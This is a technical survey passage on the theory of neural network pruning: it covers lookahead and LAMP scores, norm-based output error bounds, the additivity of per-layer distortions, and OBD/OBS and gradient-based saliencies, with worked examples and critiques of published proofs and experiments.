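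$$|w|\cdot\|W_{i-1}[j,:]\|\cdot\|W_{i+1}[:,k]\| .$$

If the incoming norms are both 1, a weight of 0.1 whose output unit has outgoing weights of norm 10 scores 1.0, while a weight of 0.5 whose output unit has outgoing weights of norm 1 scores 0.5. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 weight first, even though its score is higher.

The lookahead score also avoids a scaling problem with magnitude pruning. Multiplying all the weights entering a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing all the weights leaving it by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, but it makes magnitude pruning more likely to keep the incoming weights and remove the outgoing ones. The lookahead scores of these weights stay the same.

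Park and colleagues compared lookahead pruning with magnitude pruning on handwritten digits. In a linear network with 1,000 hidden units, pruned to 1.28% of its weights, lookahead pruning gave 92.3% accuracy without retraining, against 71.9% for magnitude pruning. In a ReLU network with four hidden layers, lookahead pruning kept the accuracy loss below one percentage point with 20% of the weights, while magnitude pruning needed 30%.

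Lookahead pruning scores each weight as if no other weight were pruned. If pruning changes only the middle layer of a linear block, the sum of the removed weights' scores still bounds the total change, by the triangle inequality. But Park and colleagues prune every layer and compute the scores from the original norms of the neighbouring layers, so the scores become a heuristic.

### Peeling off the layers of a network

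A bound for the whole network follows from applying the one-layer inequality repeatedly. Lee and colleagues consider

$$f(x)=W_d\,\sigma(W_{d-1}\,\sigma(\cdots W_1x))$$

and change only layer $i$. They use two properties of ReLU: it never increases the distance between two vectors, and it turns a zero vector into a zero vector.

The proof starts at the output. Multiplying by $W_d$ can increase the error by a factor of at most $\|W_d\|_F$, and the ReLU before it cannot increase the error at all. Repeating this for each layer above layer $i$ leaves the error that layer $i$ itself creates, which is at most $\|W_i-W_i'\|_F$ times the length of its input. The layers below are unchanged, and their norms limit how long that input can be. Altogether,

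$$\|f(x)-f'(x)\|\;\le\;\|W_i-W_i'\|_F\;\Big(\prod_{j\ne i}\|W_j\|_F\Big)\;\|x\| .$$

We can check the bound on the first matrix in this reference, whose $\Delta$ had a Frobenius norm of 0.5. With a second layer $W_2=(1,-1)$ and the input $(1,1)$, both of norm 1.41, the output falls from $2.3-1.1=1.2$ to $2.0-1.5=0.5$. This change of 0.7 is below the bound of $0.5\times1.41\times1.41=1.0$.

This is the layer-product form of the path bound. Only layer $i$ changes along the line from its original to its pruned weights, so the product of the other layers' norms bounds the Jacobian at every point on that line.

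### When pruning changes several layers

Isik, Weissman and No (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning*, point out that the bound from Lee and colleagues holds only when a single layer changes. To cover more layers, we can replace them one at a time and add up the changes. Each step then involves the norms of layers that pruning has already altered. Setting entries to zero can only lower the Frobenius norm, so the original norms remain valid and the total is at most

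$$\|x\|\,\Big(\prod_{j}\|W_j\|_F\Big)\sum_i\frac{\|W_i-W_i'\|_F}{\|W_i\|_F} .$$

Isik and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a different matrix norm, provided compression does not increase any layer's norm.

The spectral norm can break that condition because deleting an entry can increase it. For example, the matrix with rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ has a spectral norm of 1.41. Deleting the $-1$ raises it to 1.62, because that entry had been cancelling part of the others' effect.

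Dong, Chen and Pan (2017), in *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon*, measure each layer's error on data instead of bounding it. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the root-mean-square error that pruning adds to layer $k$'s result when the layer still receives its original inputs. Their Theorem 3.2 bounds the error at the output, after pruning every layer, by

$$\varepsilon_L+\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\Big(\prod_{l=k+1}^{L}\|W_l'\|_F\Big)\,\varepsilon_k .$$

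The bound multiplies each layer's error by the norms of the pruned layers above it. The norms of the layers below do not appear, because $\varepsilon_k$ already accounts for the real inputs to layer $k$.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the product can be large, but argue that this does little harm because the network's output grows by the same factor. The output grows that much only if the layers stretch the signal by their Frobenius norms, which they usually don't. For example, an n × n identity matrix has Frobenius norm √n but leaves every vector's length unchanged.

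Their experiments suggest that a small measured error matters more than a small $\|\Delta\|_F$. Their method chooses which weights to prune by the effect on the layer's output, then adjusts the remaining weights. On LeNet-300-100, a small digit classifier with an error rate of 1.76%, it kept 7% of the weights and had an error rate of 3.10% before retraining. Magnitude pruning to 8% of the weights gave an error rate of 81.32%. Retraining reduced the error rates to 1.82% and 1.95%, respectively.

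A third bound uses spectral norms and allows them to grow a little. Guha, Dubey and Huo (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for MBP via Sparse Matrix Sketching*, take it from a 2017 result by Neyshabur and colleagues. If each of the $L$ layers moves by at most $1/L$ of its spectral norm, then

$$\|f(x)-f'(x)\|\;\le\;e\,\|x\|\,\Big(\prod_l\|W_l\|_2\Big)\sum_l\frac{\|W_l-W_l'\|_2}{\|W_l\|_2} .$$

The factor $e\approx2.72$ appears because each layer's norm can grow by a factor of at most $1+1/L$, and $(1+1/L)^L$ is always below $e$.

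The condition is strict for deep networks. If a large layer's weights are independent draws from a zero-mean Gaussian, removing the smallest half changes the layer by about 27% of its spectral norm, which violates the condition in any network with more than three layers. The condition allows magnitude pruning to remove only about a quarter of the weights in a 10-layer network and about 6% in a 100-layer network. Guha and colleagues also assume Gaussian weights and analyse a randomized version of magnitude pruning that removes smaller weights with higher probability.

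### From the bound to the LAMP score

Magnitude pruning can be uniform, removing the same fraction of weights from each layer, or global, comparing all the weights in the network with one threshold. A global threshold can remove every weight in a layer whose weights are small.

Lee and colleagues use their bound to choose. They imagine removing one weight at a time and rewrite the bound as the product of all the layers' norms times $\|W_i-W_i'\|_F/\|W_i\|_F$. The product is the same for every candidate, so only the ratio matters. The smaller weights in the layer have already gone by the time a given weight is next in line, so the squared ratio for weight $w_u$ is

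$$\text{score}(w_u)=\frac{w_u^2}{\text{sum of }w_v^2\text{ over }w_u\text{ and all larger weights in the layer}} .$$

This is the LAMP (layer-adaptive magnitude-based pruning) score. The method removes the weights with the lowest scores across the whole network. Here are the scores for two layers of four weights each.

| Layer A | Score | Layer B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16/16 = 1 | 0.4 | 0.16/0.16 = 1 |
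| 2 | 4/20 = 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.16/0.32 = 0.50 |
| 1 | 1/21 = 0.048 | 0.3 | 0.09/0.41 = 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.25/21.25 = 0.012 | 0.3 | 0.09/0.50 = 0.18 |

Global pruning removes four of the eight weights by deleting all of layer B, which disconnects the network. Uniform pruning removes two weights from each layer. LAMP removes 0.5, 1 and 2 from layer A and one 0.3 from layer B. The largest weight in a layer always scores 1, so LAMP doesn't empty a layer while other layers still have weights with lower scores. Multiplying a whole layer by a nonzero constant doesn't change its scores.

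LAMP is greedy and does not always minimise the bound for several layers. In this example, the relative changes sum to 0.92 for LAMP and 0.84 for uniform pruning. Methods that choose all the layers' sparsities jointly can avoid this.

Lee and colleagues tested LAMP on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. They repeatedly removed 20% of the surviving weights and retrained. The table shows average accuracy over five runs; guessing would give 10%.

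| Weights kept | Global | Uniform | LAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.87% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| 1.15% | 81.6% | 55.7% | 91.1% |
| 0.47% | 41.9% | 26.4% | 89.6% |
| 0.12% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 84.9% |

The gap is small until pruning becomes extreme. LAMP also depends less on gradual pruning. With 1.15% of the weights kept, pruning gradually instead of all at once added 1.09 points for LAMP and 41.62 for uniform pruning.

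A stronger baseline is the Erdős–Rényi kernel rule, which sets each layer's sparsity from its dimensions alone. It reached 81.5% accuracy on VGG-16 with 0.12% of the weights kept. On ResNet-20 its average accuracy was higher than LAMP's at seven of ten sparsities, although the differences were small.

The advantage nearly disappeared on a small transformer language model, where Lee and colleagues pruned only the attention layers. With 3.52% of those weights left, perplexity on one dataset was 91.2 for LAMP, 92.3 for global pruning and 92.4 for uniform pruning. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Lee and colleagues suggest that transformer layers have similar widths, which leaves less to gain from pruning them by different amounts.

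These results show that the score is useful, but they are weak evidence about the bound. Lee and colleagues measure accuracy after retraining, and they speculate that low distortion before retraining is linked to good accuracy afterwards.

### How loose the bounds are

The product of layer norms grows exponentially with depth. Suppose we prune one layer of a 10-layer network in which every layer has the same Frobenius norm. The inputs have length 1, the pruned layer has a million Gaussian-distributed weights, and we want to guarantee that the output changes by at most 1.

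| | Every norm is 2 | Every norm is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the other nine norms | 512 | 1,953,125 |
| Product of all ten norms | 1,024 | 9,765,625 |
| Bound after removing half of the layer | 273 | 2.6 million |
| Weights we can remove with the guarantee | about 12,000 | about 27 |

The guarantee covers the removal of 1.2% of one layer when the norms are 2, but only 27 weights out of a million when they are 5. Real networks tolerate far more pruning. The ReLU network that Park and colleagues tested lost less than one percentage point of accuracy after magnitude pruning removed 70% of its weights.

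Norms this large are realistic. *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder, 2025) reports that the largest spectral norm among the MLP layers was about 5.5 in a trained TinyBERT, a small language model, and 3.2 in a trained ResMLP, an image model. Frobenius norms are usually much larger.

The bound is loose because it assumes that the error points in the direction each later layer stretches most and that the ReLUs let all of it through. Using Frobenius norms instead of spectral norms loosens it further. For a 1,000-by-1,000 Gaussian matrix, the Frobenius norm is about 16 times the spectral norm, so over ten such layers the product of Frobenius norms is about a trillion times the product of spectral norms.

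LAMP can still work because the product cancels out when it compares weights. But its ranking is reliable only if the bound is about equally loose for every layer, which the proof doesn't guarantee.

### Which architectures the proofs cover

Lee and colleagues' proof covers fully connected networks without biases, with ReLU or another activation that has the same two properties. It also covers convolutional layers, since a convolution is multiplication by a large matrix that repeats the filter's weights. On an $r$-by-$r$ image with wrap-around edges, each weight appears $r^2$ times, so the matrix's Frobenius norm is $r$ times the filter's. That factor cancels in the LAMP score but remains in the bound.

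The proof does not cover several of the networks in the experiments. ResNet-20 and EfficientNet-B0, for example, have residual connections, as transformers do. Two blocks that each add $w_ix$ to their input $x$ compute $(1+w_2)(1+w_1)x$. If $w_2=0$, the product bound on the change from removing $w_1$ is zero, but the output changes by $w_1x$. Replacing the norm of each earlier or later block with one plus that norm makes the bound valid but looser.

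Transformers also have attention layers. He and Zhou (2024), in *Data-independent Module-aware Pruning for Hierarchical Vision Transformers*, use the bound for Swin Transformers, image models that compute attention within small windows. In the proof, they write the whole network as a stack of matrices and ReLUs and mention attention only in a footnote, where they say that attention layers include similar matrix multiplications for queries, keys and values. They describe the residual connections in the appendix but leave them out of the proof.

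Attention is not a stack of this kind, because it multiplies queries by keys and applies a softmax to the result. Take one attention head and two positions with inputs 10 and 0. Let the query and key weights be 0.1 and the value weight be 1. The first position's scores are 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into shares of 0.73 and 0.27, so its output is 7.3. Removing the query weight makes the shares equal and the output 5, a change of 2.3. This exceeds the bound of $0.1\times0.1\times1\times10=0.1$ obtained by treating the three weights as stacked layers.

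The ranking still helped in practice. With half of Swin-B's parameters removed, He and Zhou's method gave 78.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 15.3% for uniform magnitude pruning. This result is evidence for spreading sparsity unevenly across layers, but the theorem does not explain it.

### Wide networks and controllers

Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues prove in *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2021) that, at any fixed sparsity, the relative error $\|\Delta\|/\|W\|$ from magnitude pruning can become arbitrarily small as the network grows. They assume that the weights become independent and follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large weights make up most of the norm. They do not prove that training produces this limit. With Gaussian weights, the relative error instead stays the same at any width.

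El Cheairi and colleagues prove, without assumptions about the distribution of the weights, that a sufficiently wide network has a sparse version with a similar output. They use a randomized procedure instead of magnitude pruning. To keep a fraction $p$ of the weights, the procedure sets a weight to zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise divides it by $p$. This keeps the weight's average value the same, so the first-order change in the loss averages to zero and only higher-order terms remain. The procedure handles weights one at a time, starting with the one whose replacement changes the loss least on average. It also scales down any layer output whose norm exceeds a set limit, because pruning can increase a matrix's spectral norm.

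The theorem requires inputs of limited length, activations with slopes of at most 1, limits on spectral norms and individual weights, and particular layer shapes. One allowed shape is a layer with many more inputs than outputs. With the constants measured for TinyBERT and half of the weights kept, the ratio of inputs to outputs must be at least $2{,}600/\delta$, where $\delta$ is a constant that the paper does not specify. Layers in ordinary language models have far smaller ratios. The error bound also contains the largest spectral norm raised to twice the number of layers, so it grows exponentially with depth, as the older bounds do.

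*Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (Shamrai, 2025) applies the peeling argument to networks that control robots and drones, in order to bound before deployment how far pruning can move the control signal. For one pruned layer, the bound is the spectral norm of the change in its weight matrix times a constant that depends on the input's norm, the biases and the other layers' spectral norms. The bound covers fully connected networks whose activations have slopes of at most 1. It limits the error in a single control signal but does not guarantee anything about the path the robot then takes.

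The paper incorrectly lists GELU, a common smooth alternative to ReLU, among the activations it covers. GELU's slope reaches 1.13, which could multiply the error by up to 3.4 over ten layers.

The second problem is that the extension to several pruned layers adds up the one-layer bounds using the original spectral norms throughout, which can give a bound smaller than the actual output change. For example, suppose a network has two 64-by-64 ReLU layers with orthogonal weight matrices whose entries are all $1/8$ or $-1/8$, with 36 positive and 28 negative entries in each row. Deleting the negative entries changes each matrix by 3.5 in spectral norm, so the formula gives a bound of $3.5+3.5=7$ for inputs of length 1. But for the input whose 64 entries are all $1/8$, the output changes by 19.25. The deletions raise each layer's spectral norm from 1 to 4.5, and using 4.5 for the layer that has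 already changed gives $3.5+3.5\times4.5=19.25$, which equals the actual change.

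## Adding up the damage from separate layers in image networks

The bounds above are guaranteed but too loose to show how many weights each layer can lose. Xu and colleagues take a more direct approach for image classifiers. They prune one layer at a time, measure how far the network's output moves, and treat the damage from pruning every layer as the sum of those measurements. If $\delta_i$ is the output distortion from pruning only layer $i$ of a network with $l$ layers, they claim that

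$$E\,\|f(W+\Delta)-f(W)\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{l}E(\delta_i).$$

This additivity property would make it much easier to choose each layer's sparsity, because the damage from pruning one layer would not depend on how the others are pruned.

### The proof

Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in layer $i$'s weights and $J_i$ the part of the output Jacobian that belongs to that layer. The first-order expansion, used without its remainder, makes the change in output a sum of one vector per layer, $a_i=J_i\Delta_i$. The squared length of that sum is

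$$\Big\|\sum_i a_i\Big\|^2=\sum_i\|a_i\|^2+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\cdot a_j .$$

The terms $\|a_i\|^2$ are the separate layers' distortions, and they add up to the expected total distortion only if the cross terms $a_i\cdot a_j$ average out to zero. To remove the cross terms, Xu and colleagues assume that $E(\Delta_i)E(\Delta_j)=0$ for any two different layers and replace the average of each product with the product of the averages.

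The proof replaces the average of a product with the product of the averages for every pair of layers, but this is wrong when a layer is paired with itself. For example, a number that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has an average of 0, but its square has an average of 1. As written, the step would erase nearly all the distortion that the proof is meant to keep, and the next line restores it without explanation. The proof works if we split the averages only for different layers and assume that the layers' changes are independent, each with an average of zero.

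### A pruned network has only one Δ

Those assumptions describe random weight changes, but magnitude pruning is not random. For a given mask, $\Delta$ is fixed and only the inputs vary. The cross terms then vanish only if $a_i\cdot a_j$ averages to about zero over the inputs, either because the output changes from different layers are nearly orthogonal or because positive and negative products cancel.

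Small departures from orthogonality matter when there are many layers. Suppose that pruning each of 35 layers alone moves the output by the same distance, and that the cosine of the angle between any two of these movements is 0.1. The true distortion, measured as squared distance, is then $1+34\times0.1=4.4$ times the sum of the separate distortions, compared with 1.1 times for two layers.

Xu and colleagues take the assumption from *Adaptive Quantization for Deep Neural Network* (Zhou, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), where it is better justified. Quantization rounds weights so they can be stored with fewer bits. Rounding moves a weight up or down by at most half a step, so the errors average about zero and depend little on the weight's sign. Zhou and colleagues write out the cross term, drop it because the errors are independent, and require the errors to be much smaller than the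 weights. Pruning breaks that last condition because removing a weight creates an error as large as the weight itself.

Zhou and colleagues also tested additivity on four image networks, including VGG-16 and a ResNet. The sum of the separate layers' distortions matched the total distortion when the rounding errors were small, but became inaccurate when they were large. They argue that this mismatch doesn't matter because the networks' accuracy is already close to zero by then.

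### A chain of 32 weights

An example separates the two ways that adding can fail. Let the output be the product of 32 weights, one per layer, $f=w_1w_2\cdots w_{32}$, with every weight equal to 1. Compression shrinks each weight by 5%. Shrinking one weight alone changes the output by −0.05, so the first-order estimate is exact for any single layer. The table shows what happens when several weights shrink together.

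| Weights in the chain | First-order change | Actual change | Sum of separate distortions | Actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.098 | 0.005 | 0.0095 |
| 8 | −0.40 | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 32 | −1.60 | −0.81 | 0.08 | 0.65 |

With 32 weights, the linear prediction is a change of −1.6, which would take the output from 1 to −0.6. The actual output is $0.95^{32}=0.19$, a change of −0.81. The linear prediction overshoots for the same reason as in the earlier product of two weights.

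The sum of separate distortions, by contrast, is about eight times too small, because all 32 changes push the output in the same direction and the sum omits the cross terms. If each weight instead rose or fell by 5% at random, the average distortion would be 0.083, very close to the sum of 0.08. Adding the distortions therefore works well for random errors but badly for errors that all push the output in the same direction.

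Pruning tends to produce the second kind. Let $\rho_i$ be the share of layer $i$'s squared norm that pruning removes. Then $\Delta_i$ equals $-\rho_iW_i$ plus a part perpendicular to $W_i$. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying any one layer by a positive constant multiplies the output by the same constant, so the $-\rho_iW_i$ part shrinks the output by the fraction $\rho_i$. With Gaussian weights, $\rho_i$ reaches 5% when magnitude pruning removes about 45% of the layer's weights. The perpendicular part may add to this effect or offset it, and biases and residual connections break the scaling rule, so the chain is not a model of a real ResNet.

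### Sharing out the sparsity

The method relies on the Taylor expansion less than the proof does. Xu and colleagues prune each layer alone to 100 sparsity levels and measure the output distortion of the whole network each time, using 1,024 calibration images for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet. These measurements include any non-linear response to a single layer's change, so the method needs the expansion only to justify adding the layers' distortions together.

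Dynamic programming then finds the combination of sparsities with the lowest total damage. It solves the problem for one layer, then two, then three, keeping only the lowest total for each number of removed weights. In this made-up example, we want to remove three blocks of weights from three layers.

| Blocks removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion from layer A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
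| Distortion from layer B | 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Best split between A and B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Distortion from layer C | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 12 |

The best choice is two blocks from C and one from A, for a total of 2.5, compared with 3.5 for one block from each layer. The search never needs to revisit how A and B share their blocks, so it avoids checking all $10^{70}$ combinations for 35 layers with 100 levels each. The calculation took 0.46 seconds for ResNet-32 and 2.08 seconds for ResNet-50. Measuring the curves takes longer, about 18 minutes for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

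Xu and colleagues say that dynamic programming finds the global optimum, but it minimizes the sum of the layers' distortions, which equals the true distortion only if additivity holds. Their implementation speeds up each step with a ternary search, which can miss the minimum if the curve has more than one dip.

The method adjusts the curves in two ways that take it further from the theorem. It uses the largest distortion among the calibration images, whereas the theorem concerns average distortion, and the worst image for one layer may not be the worst for another. It also filters out points where a curve rises and then falls again, treating them as noise.

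The choice of sparsities can still be good when the sum is wrong. If the sum is too low by the same factor for every combination, the best combination stays the same. The error matters when that factor differs between combinations, for example when pruning either of two layers alone does little damage but pruning both does a lot.

### How well the sums match

Xu and colleagues tested additivity on a trained ResNet-32 by pruning two neighbouring layers together and comparing the distortion with the sum of the distortions from pruning each layer alone. At sparsities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%, the two values were close for almost all the points. In the chain of weights, the distortion for a pair is 1.9 times the sum, so the layers of the real network interfered with each other far less. But a test on pairs would hardly detect the cosine of 0.1 that makes the distortion 4.4 times the sum for 35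 layers.

Xu and colleagues also plotted predicted against actual distortion. The points lay close to the diagonal, but the error grew beyond about 50% sparsity, as the researchers had expected.

Studies of quantization disagree about how much the interactions between layers matter. *Efficient and Effective Methods for Mixed Precision Neural Network Quantization* (2023) supports adding up the layers' separate effects. It trained 135 versions of ResNet-50 with random mixtures of 2-bit and 4-bit layers, and a linear regression on the layers' precisions predicted their accuracy well. Regression is an easier test to pass than adding separate measurements, because the fitted coefficients can absorb part of the average interaction. The networks also had 30 epochs of training to adapt.

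*Augmenting Hessians with Inter-Layer Dependencies for Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2023) found better quantization configurations by adding a measured interaction for each pair of layers. For $l$ layers, this takes $l(l-1)/2+l$ evaluations of the model, or 1,485 for 54 layers. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Deep Vision Models with Integer Quadratic Programming* (2023) also measures dependencies between layers, in ResNets, MobileNets and vision transformers.

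The problem is clearer with larger changes. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset layers of trained networks to their values from before training. Resetting one residual block at a time in a ResNet-152 raised its error rate on CIFAR-10 from 8.54% to an average of 8.74%. Resetting all the individually harmless layers together did not perform well, although a more careful choice of about half the layers worked much better. The damage therefore depends on which layers are reset together, which separate measurements cannot capture.

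Frantar and Alistarh (2022), in *SPDY*, use the same kind of dynamic programming to make pruned networks run faster, and call additive errors "a strong assumption". Without fine-tuning, a ResNet-34 pruned to run 3.5 times faster reached 42.4% accuracy with equal sparsity in every layer, 46.1% when the layers were scored by adding their separately measured rises in loss, and 51.7% with their own method. Their method also adds up a score for each layer, but it adjusts the scores by testing the whole pruned network on calibration data, so part of its advantage may come from effects that separate measurements miss.

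In language models, the combined error can be larger or smaller than the sum of the layer errors. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) reports that the sum is systematically too low, while *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) studies later layers that compensate for earlier errors.

### The comparison with LAMP

Xu and colleagues compare their method mainly with LAMP, the norm-based score from the previous section. Both methods remove the smallest weights within each layer, but they divide the sparsity between layers differently. Most comparisons match the number of arithmetic operations in the pruned networks, not their sparsity. Before pruning, ResNet-32 has 94.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 has 76.1% on ImageNet.

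| Network | Method | Sparsity | Operations left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | LAMP | 79.0% | 36.0% | 92.6% |
| | Xu and colleagues | 58.7% | 34.5% | 93.6% |
| | LAMP | 95.5% | 11.0% | 90.0% |
| | Xu and colleagues | 86.6% | 11.3% | 92.6% |
| | LAMP | 98.9% | 3.3% | 83.7% |
| | Xu and colleagues | 95.5% | 3.6% | 90.8% |
| ResNet-50 | LAMP | 89.3% | 26.1% | 72.6% |
| | Xu and colleagues | 67.2% | 28.5% | 73.5% |
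| | LAMP | 95.5% | 15.5% | 66.0% |
| | Xu and colleagues | 95.5% | 2.9% | 66.1% |

The paper highlights a 7.2-point accuracy gain over LAMP for ResNet-32 with about 3% of the operations left, but LAMP has removed 98.9% of the weights there and the new method 95.5%. When both remove 95.5%, the gain is 0.8 points. For ResNet-50 at 95.5% sparsity, the two methods are equally accurate, but the new one needs less than a fifth of LAMP's operations. The clearest gain at equal sparsity is for VGG-16 on ImageNet, where the new method reaches 59.4% accuracy and LAMP 51.6% with 98.85% of the weights removed. Each ImageNet result comes from a single run.

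Another experiment supports measuring distortion at the network's final output. When Xu and colleagues instead measured it at each layer's own output, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 74.9% for ResNet-50 and from 69.0% to 62.5% for VGG-16, at sparsities of about 60%. Both versions add up the distortions from separate layers, so the experiment does not test whether those distortions are additive.

Every row in the table lies beyond 50% sparsity, where the prediction error grows. Accuracy before fine-tuning shows how much pruning changed the network. Removing 60% of the weights in one step cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 31.2%, or to 38.1% when the curves were filtered. With fine-tuning, one-shot pruning to 58% sparsity gave 75.6%. Fine-tuning recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, so the final figures are weak evidence of whether the predicted distortion was right.

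### Does gradual pruning keep the steps small?

Most of the main results come from gradual pruning, which reasonably answers the objection about high sparsity. Xu and colleagues remove 20% of the remaining weights, fine-tune, and repeat, so they need 20 rounds to reach 98.85% sparsity. If a layer's weights are Gaussian, removing the smallest 20% changes the layer by only 6.5% of its Frobenius norm, while removing 98.85% at once changes it by 95%.

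Alternating pruning with fine-tuning works only if fine-tuning produces new small weights. Otherwise, the next 20% of the surviving weights are larger than those already removed, and the second pruning step changes the layer by 15% of its norm instead of 6.5%. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that fine-tuning at a low learning rate leaves few small weights. Retraining from an early point in training, or repeating the full learning-rate schedule, restores them.

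Paul and colleagues also found that the safe step shrinks as sparsity rises. They treat the error as a bowl with curvature $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$, so that the weights can move a distance $r_i=\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda_i}$ before the error rises by $\varepsilon$. If a pruning step has length $R$ and $D$ weights remain, the largest fraction that pruning can remove while retraining can still find a good network is roughly

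$$\frac1D\sum_i\frac{r_i^2}{R^2+r_i^2}.$$

If every $r_i$ equals $R$, the limit is 50%. If the curvature becomes four times as large, each $r_i$ halves and the limit for a step of the same length falls to 20%. Measurements on image networks showed that curvature increased from round to round. The formula assumes random directions, and magnitude pruning could slightly exceed the limit because small weights tended to lie in flatter directions.

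Staying close to the original weights is not always necessary for good final accuracy. In Janusz and colleagues' comparison, gradual pruning overtook one-shot pruning only at about 80% sparsity. This fits the argument for small steps but does not show that the damage adds up across layers. Because the method divides the sparsity unevenly, a 20% cut to the whole network can be a much larger cut to one layer. Xu and colleagues ran the pair test before any pruning rounds, so it does not show how well the sums hold in later rounds.

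## First-order and second-order loss estimates tested on the same networks

Xu and colleagues could directly measure the damage from pruning each layer because a ResNet has only a few dozen layers. Choosing among millions of individual weights requires a saliency computed from derivatives. Researchers have built saliencies from the first-order term of the loss expansion, the second-order term, or both. Laurent and colleagues tested all three kinds on the same networks.

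### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Optimal Brain Damage (OBD), which LeCun, Denker and Solla proposed in 1990, starts from the second-order expansion of the loss. If $g_k$ is the loss gradient for weight $w_k$ and $H_{jk}$ is an entry of the Hessian, then

$$L(W+\Delta)-L(W)\approx\sum_k g_k\Delta_k+\tfrac12\sum_k H_{kk}\Delta_k^2+\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne k}H_{jk}\Delta_j\Delta_k .$$

OBD keeps only the middle sum, which takes three assumptions. The loss must be close to quadratic, so that higher-order terms don't matter. Training must have converged, so that every $g_k$ is zero. And the weights must not interact, so that the last sum is zero. Removing $w_k$ means $\Delta_k=-w_k$, which gives the saliency

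$$s_k=\tfrac12H_{kk}w_k^2 .$$

OBD would remove weights in the same order as magnitude pruning if every weight had the same curvature, but the order can reverse when curvatures differ. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1 scores 0.125, so OBD removes the larger weight first. Implementations usually replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which is easier to compute and has no negative entries on its diagonal.

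Ignoring interactions between weights makes the method computationally feasible. A small network with 260,000 weights has a Hessian with 68 billion entries, but only 260,000 of them lie on the diagonal.

Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS), from 1993, keeps the first two assumptions and drops the third. It also lets the surviving weights move to compensate for the one that goes. Among all changes with $\Delta_k=-w_k$, it picks the one that minimizes $\frac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, which is

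$$\Delta=-\frac{w_k}{[H^{-1}]_{kk}}\,H^{-1}e_k,\qquad s_k=\frac{w_k^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{kk}},$$

where $e_k$ is a vector with 1 in position $k$ and 0 elsewhere.

For example, take a unit that adds two inputs, each with a weight of 1. The inputs have an average square of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the target is the unit's original output. With half the squared error as the loss, deleting one weight raises the loss by 0.5, which is its OBD score. OBS also raises the other weight to 1.9, so the loss rises by only 0.095. Both predictions are exact because the loss is quadratic in the weights.

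OBS requires the inverse of the Hessian, which later methods approximate. Dong and colleagues apply the idea behind OBS to one layer's output at a time, as do several methods for language models.

### Weight times gradient

If training has not converged, the first-order term is not zero, and $\lvert g_kw_k\rvert$ is a saliency that can be computed in one backward pass. The idea is slightly older than OBD. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky gave each unit a gate, which is a multiplier equal to 1, and scored the unit by the slope of the loss with respect to its gate. By the chain rule, that slope is the sum of weight times gradient over the weights that feed the unit.

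But the average gradient of a well-trained network is close to zero, so all these scores would be too. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by squaring the product of weight and gradient on each small batch before averaging. If a weight's gradient is +0.2 on half of the batches and −0.2 on the other half, the average gradient is 0, but the average squared gradient is 0.04.

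Squaring also makes this first-order score rank weights by curvature at a minimum, much as OBD does. Near a minimum, the average squared gradient is the gradient's variance, and Molchanov and colleagues point out that for a log-likelihood loss this estimates the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Laurent and colleagues note that the Fisher matrix equals $G$ for networks that output probabilities. When gradients are computed on single examples, the average of $(g_kw_k)^2$ is therefore about $G_{kk}w_k^2$, or twice the OBD score.

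To check their score, Molchanov and colleagues set the filters of networks trained on ImageNet to zero one at a time and recorded the change in loss. They then compared the resulting ranking with the ranking their score predicted, by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Network | Weight times gradient | Size of the filter's weights |
|---|---|---|
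| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.587 |
| VGG11 with batch normalization | 0.999 | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.300 |

The first-order score predicts the importance of single filters well, and much better than weight size does. In tests on a smaller ResNet-18, a second-order score had a correlation of 0.957, compared with 0.924 for the first-order score, 0.901 for OBD and 0.861 for weight size.

These results depend on whether the gate sits before or after batch normalization, which rescales each feature map to a standard mean and variance and then applies a learned scale and shift. The figures above come from gates placed after it. With the gates before it, the first-order correlation on the ResNet-18 fell from 0.924 to 0.295, and the second-order one from 0.957 to 0.286. A likely reason is that batch normalization cancels any rescaling of its input. Lowering the gate from 1 to 0.9 then changes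 nothing, so the slope is close to zero, even though lowering it to 0 deletes the feature map.

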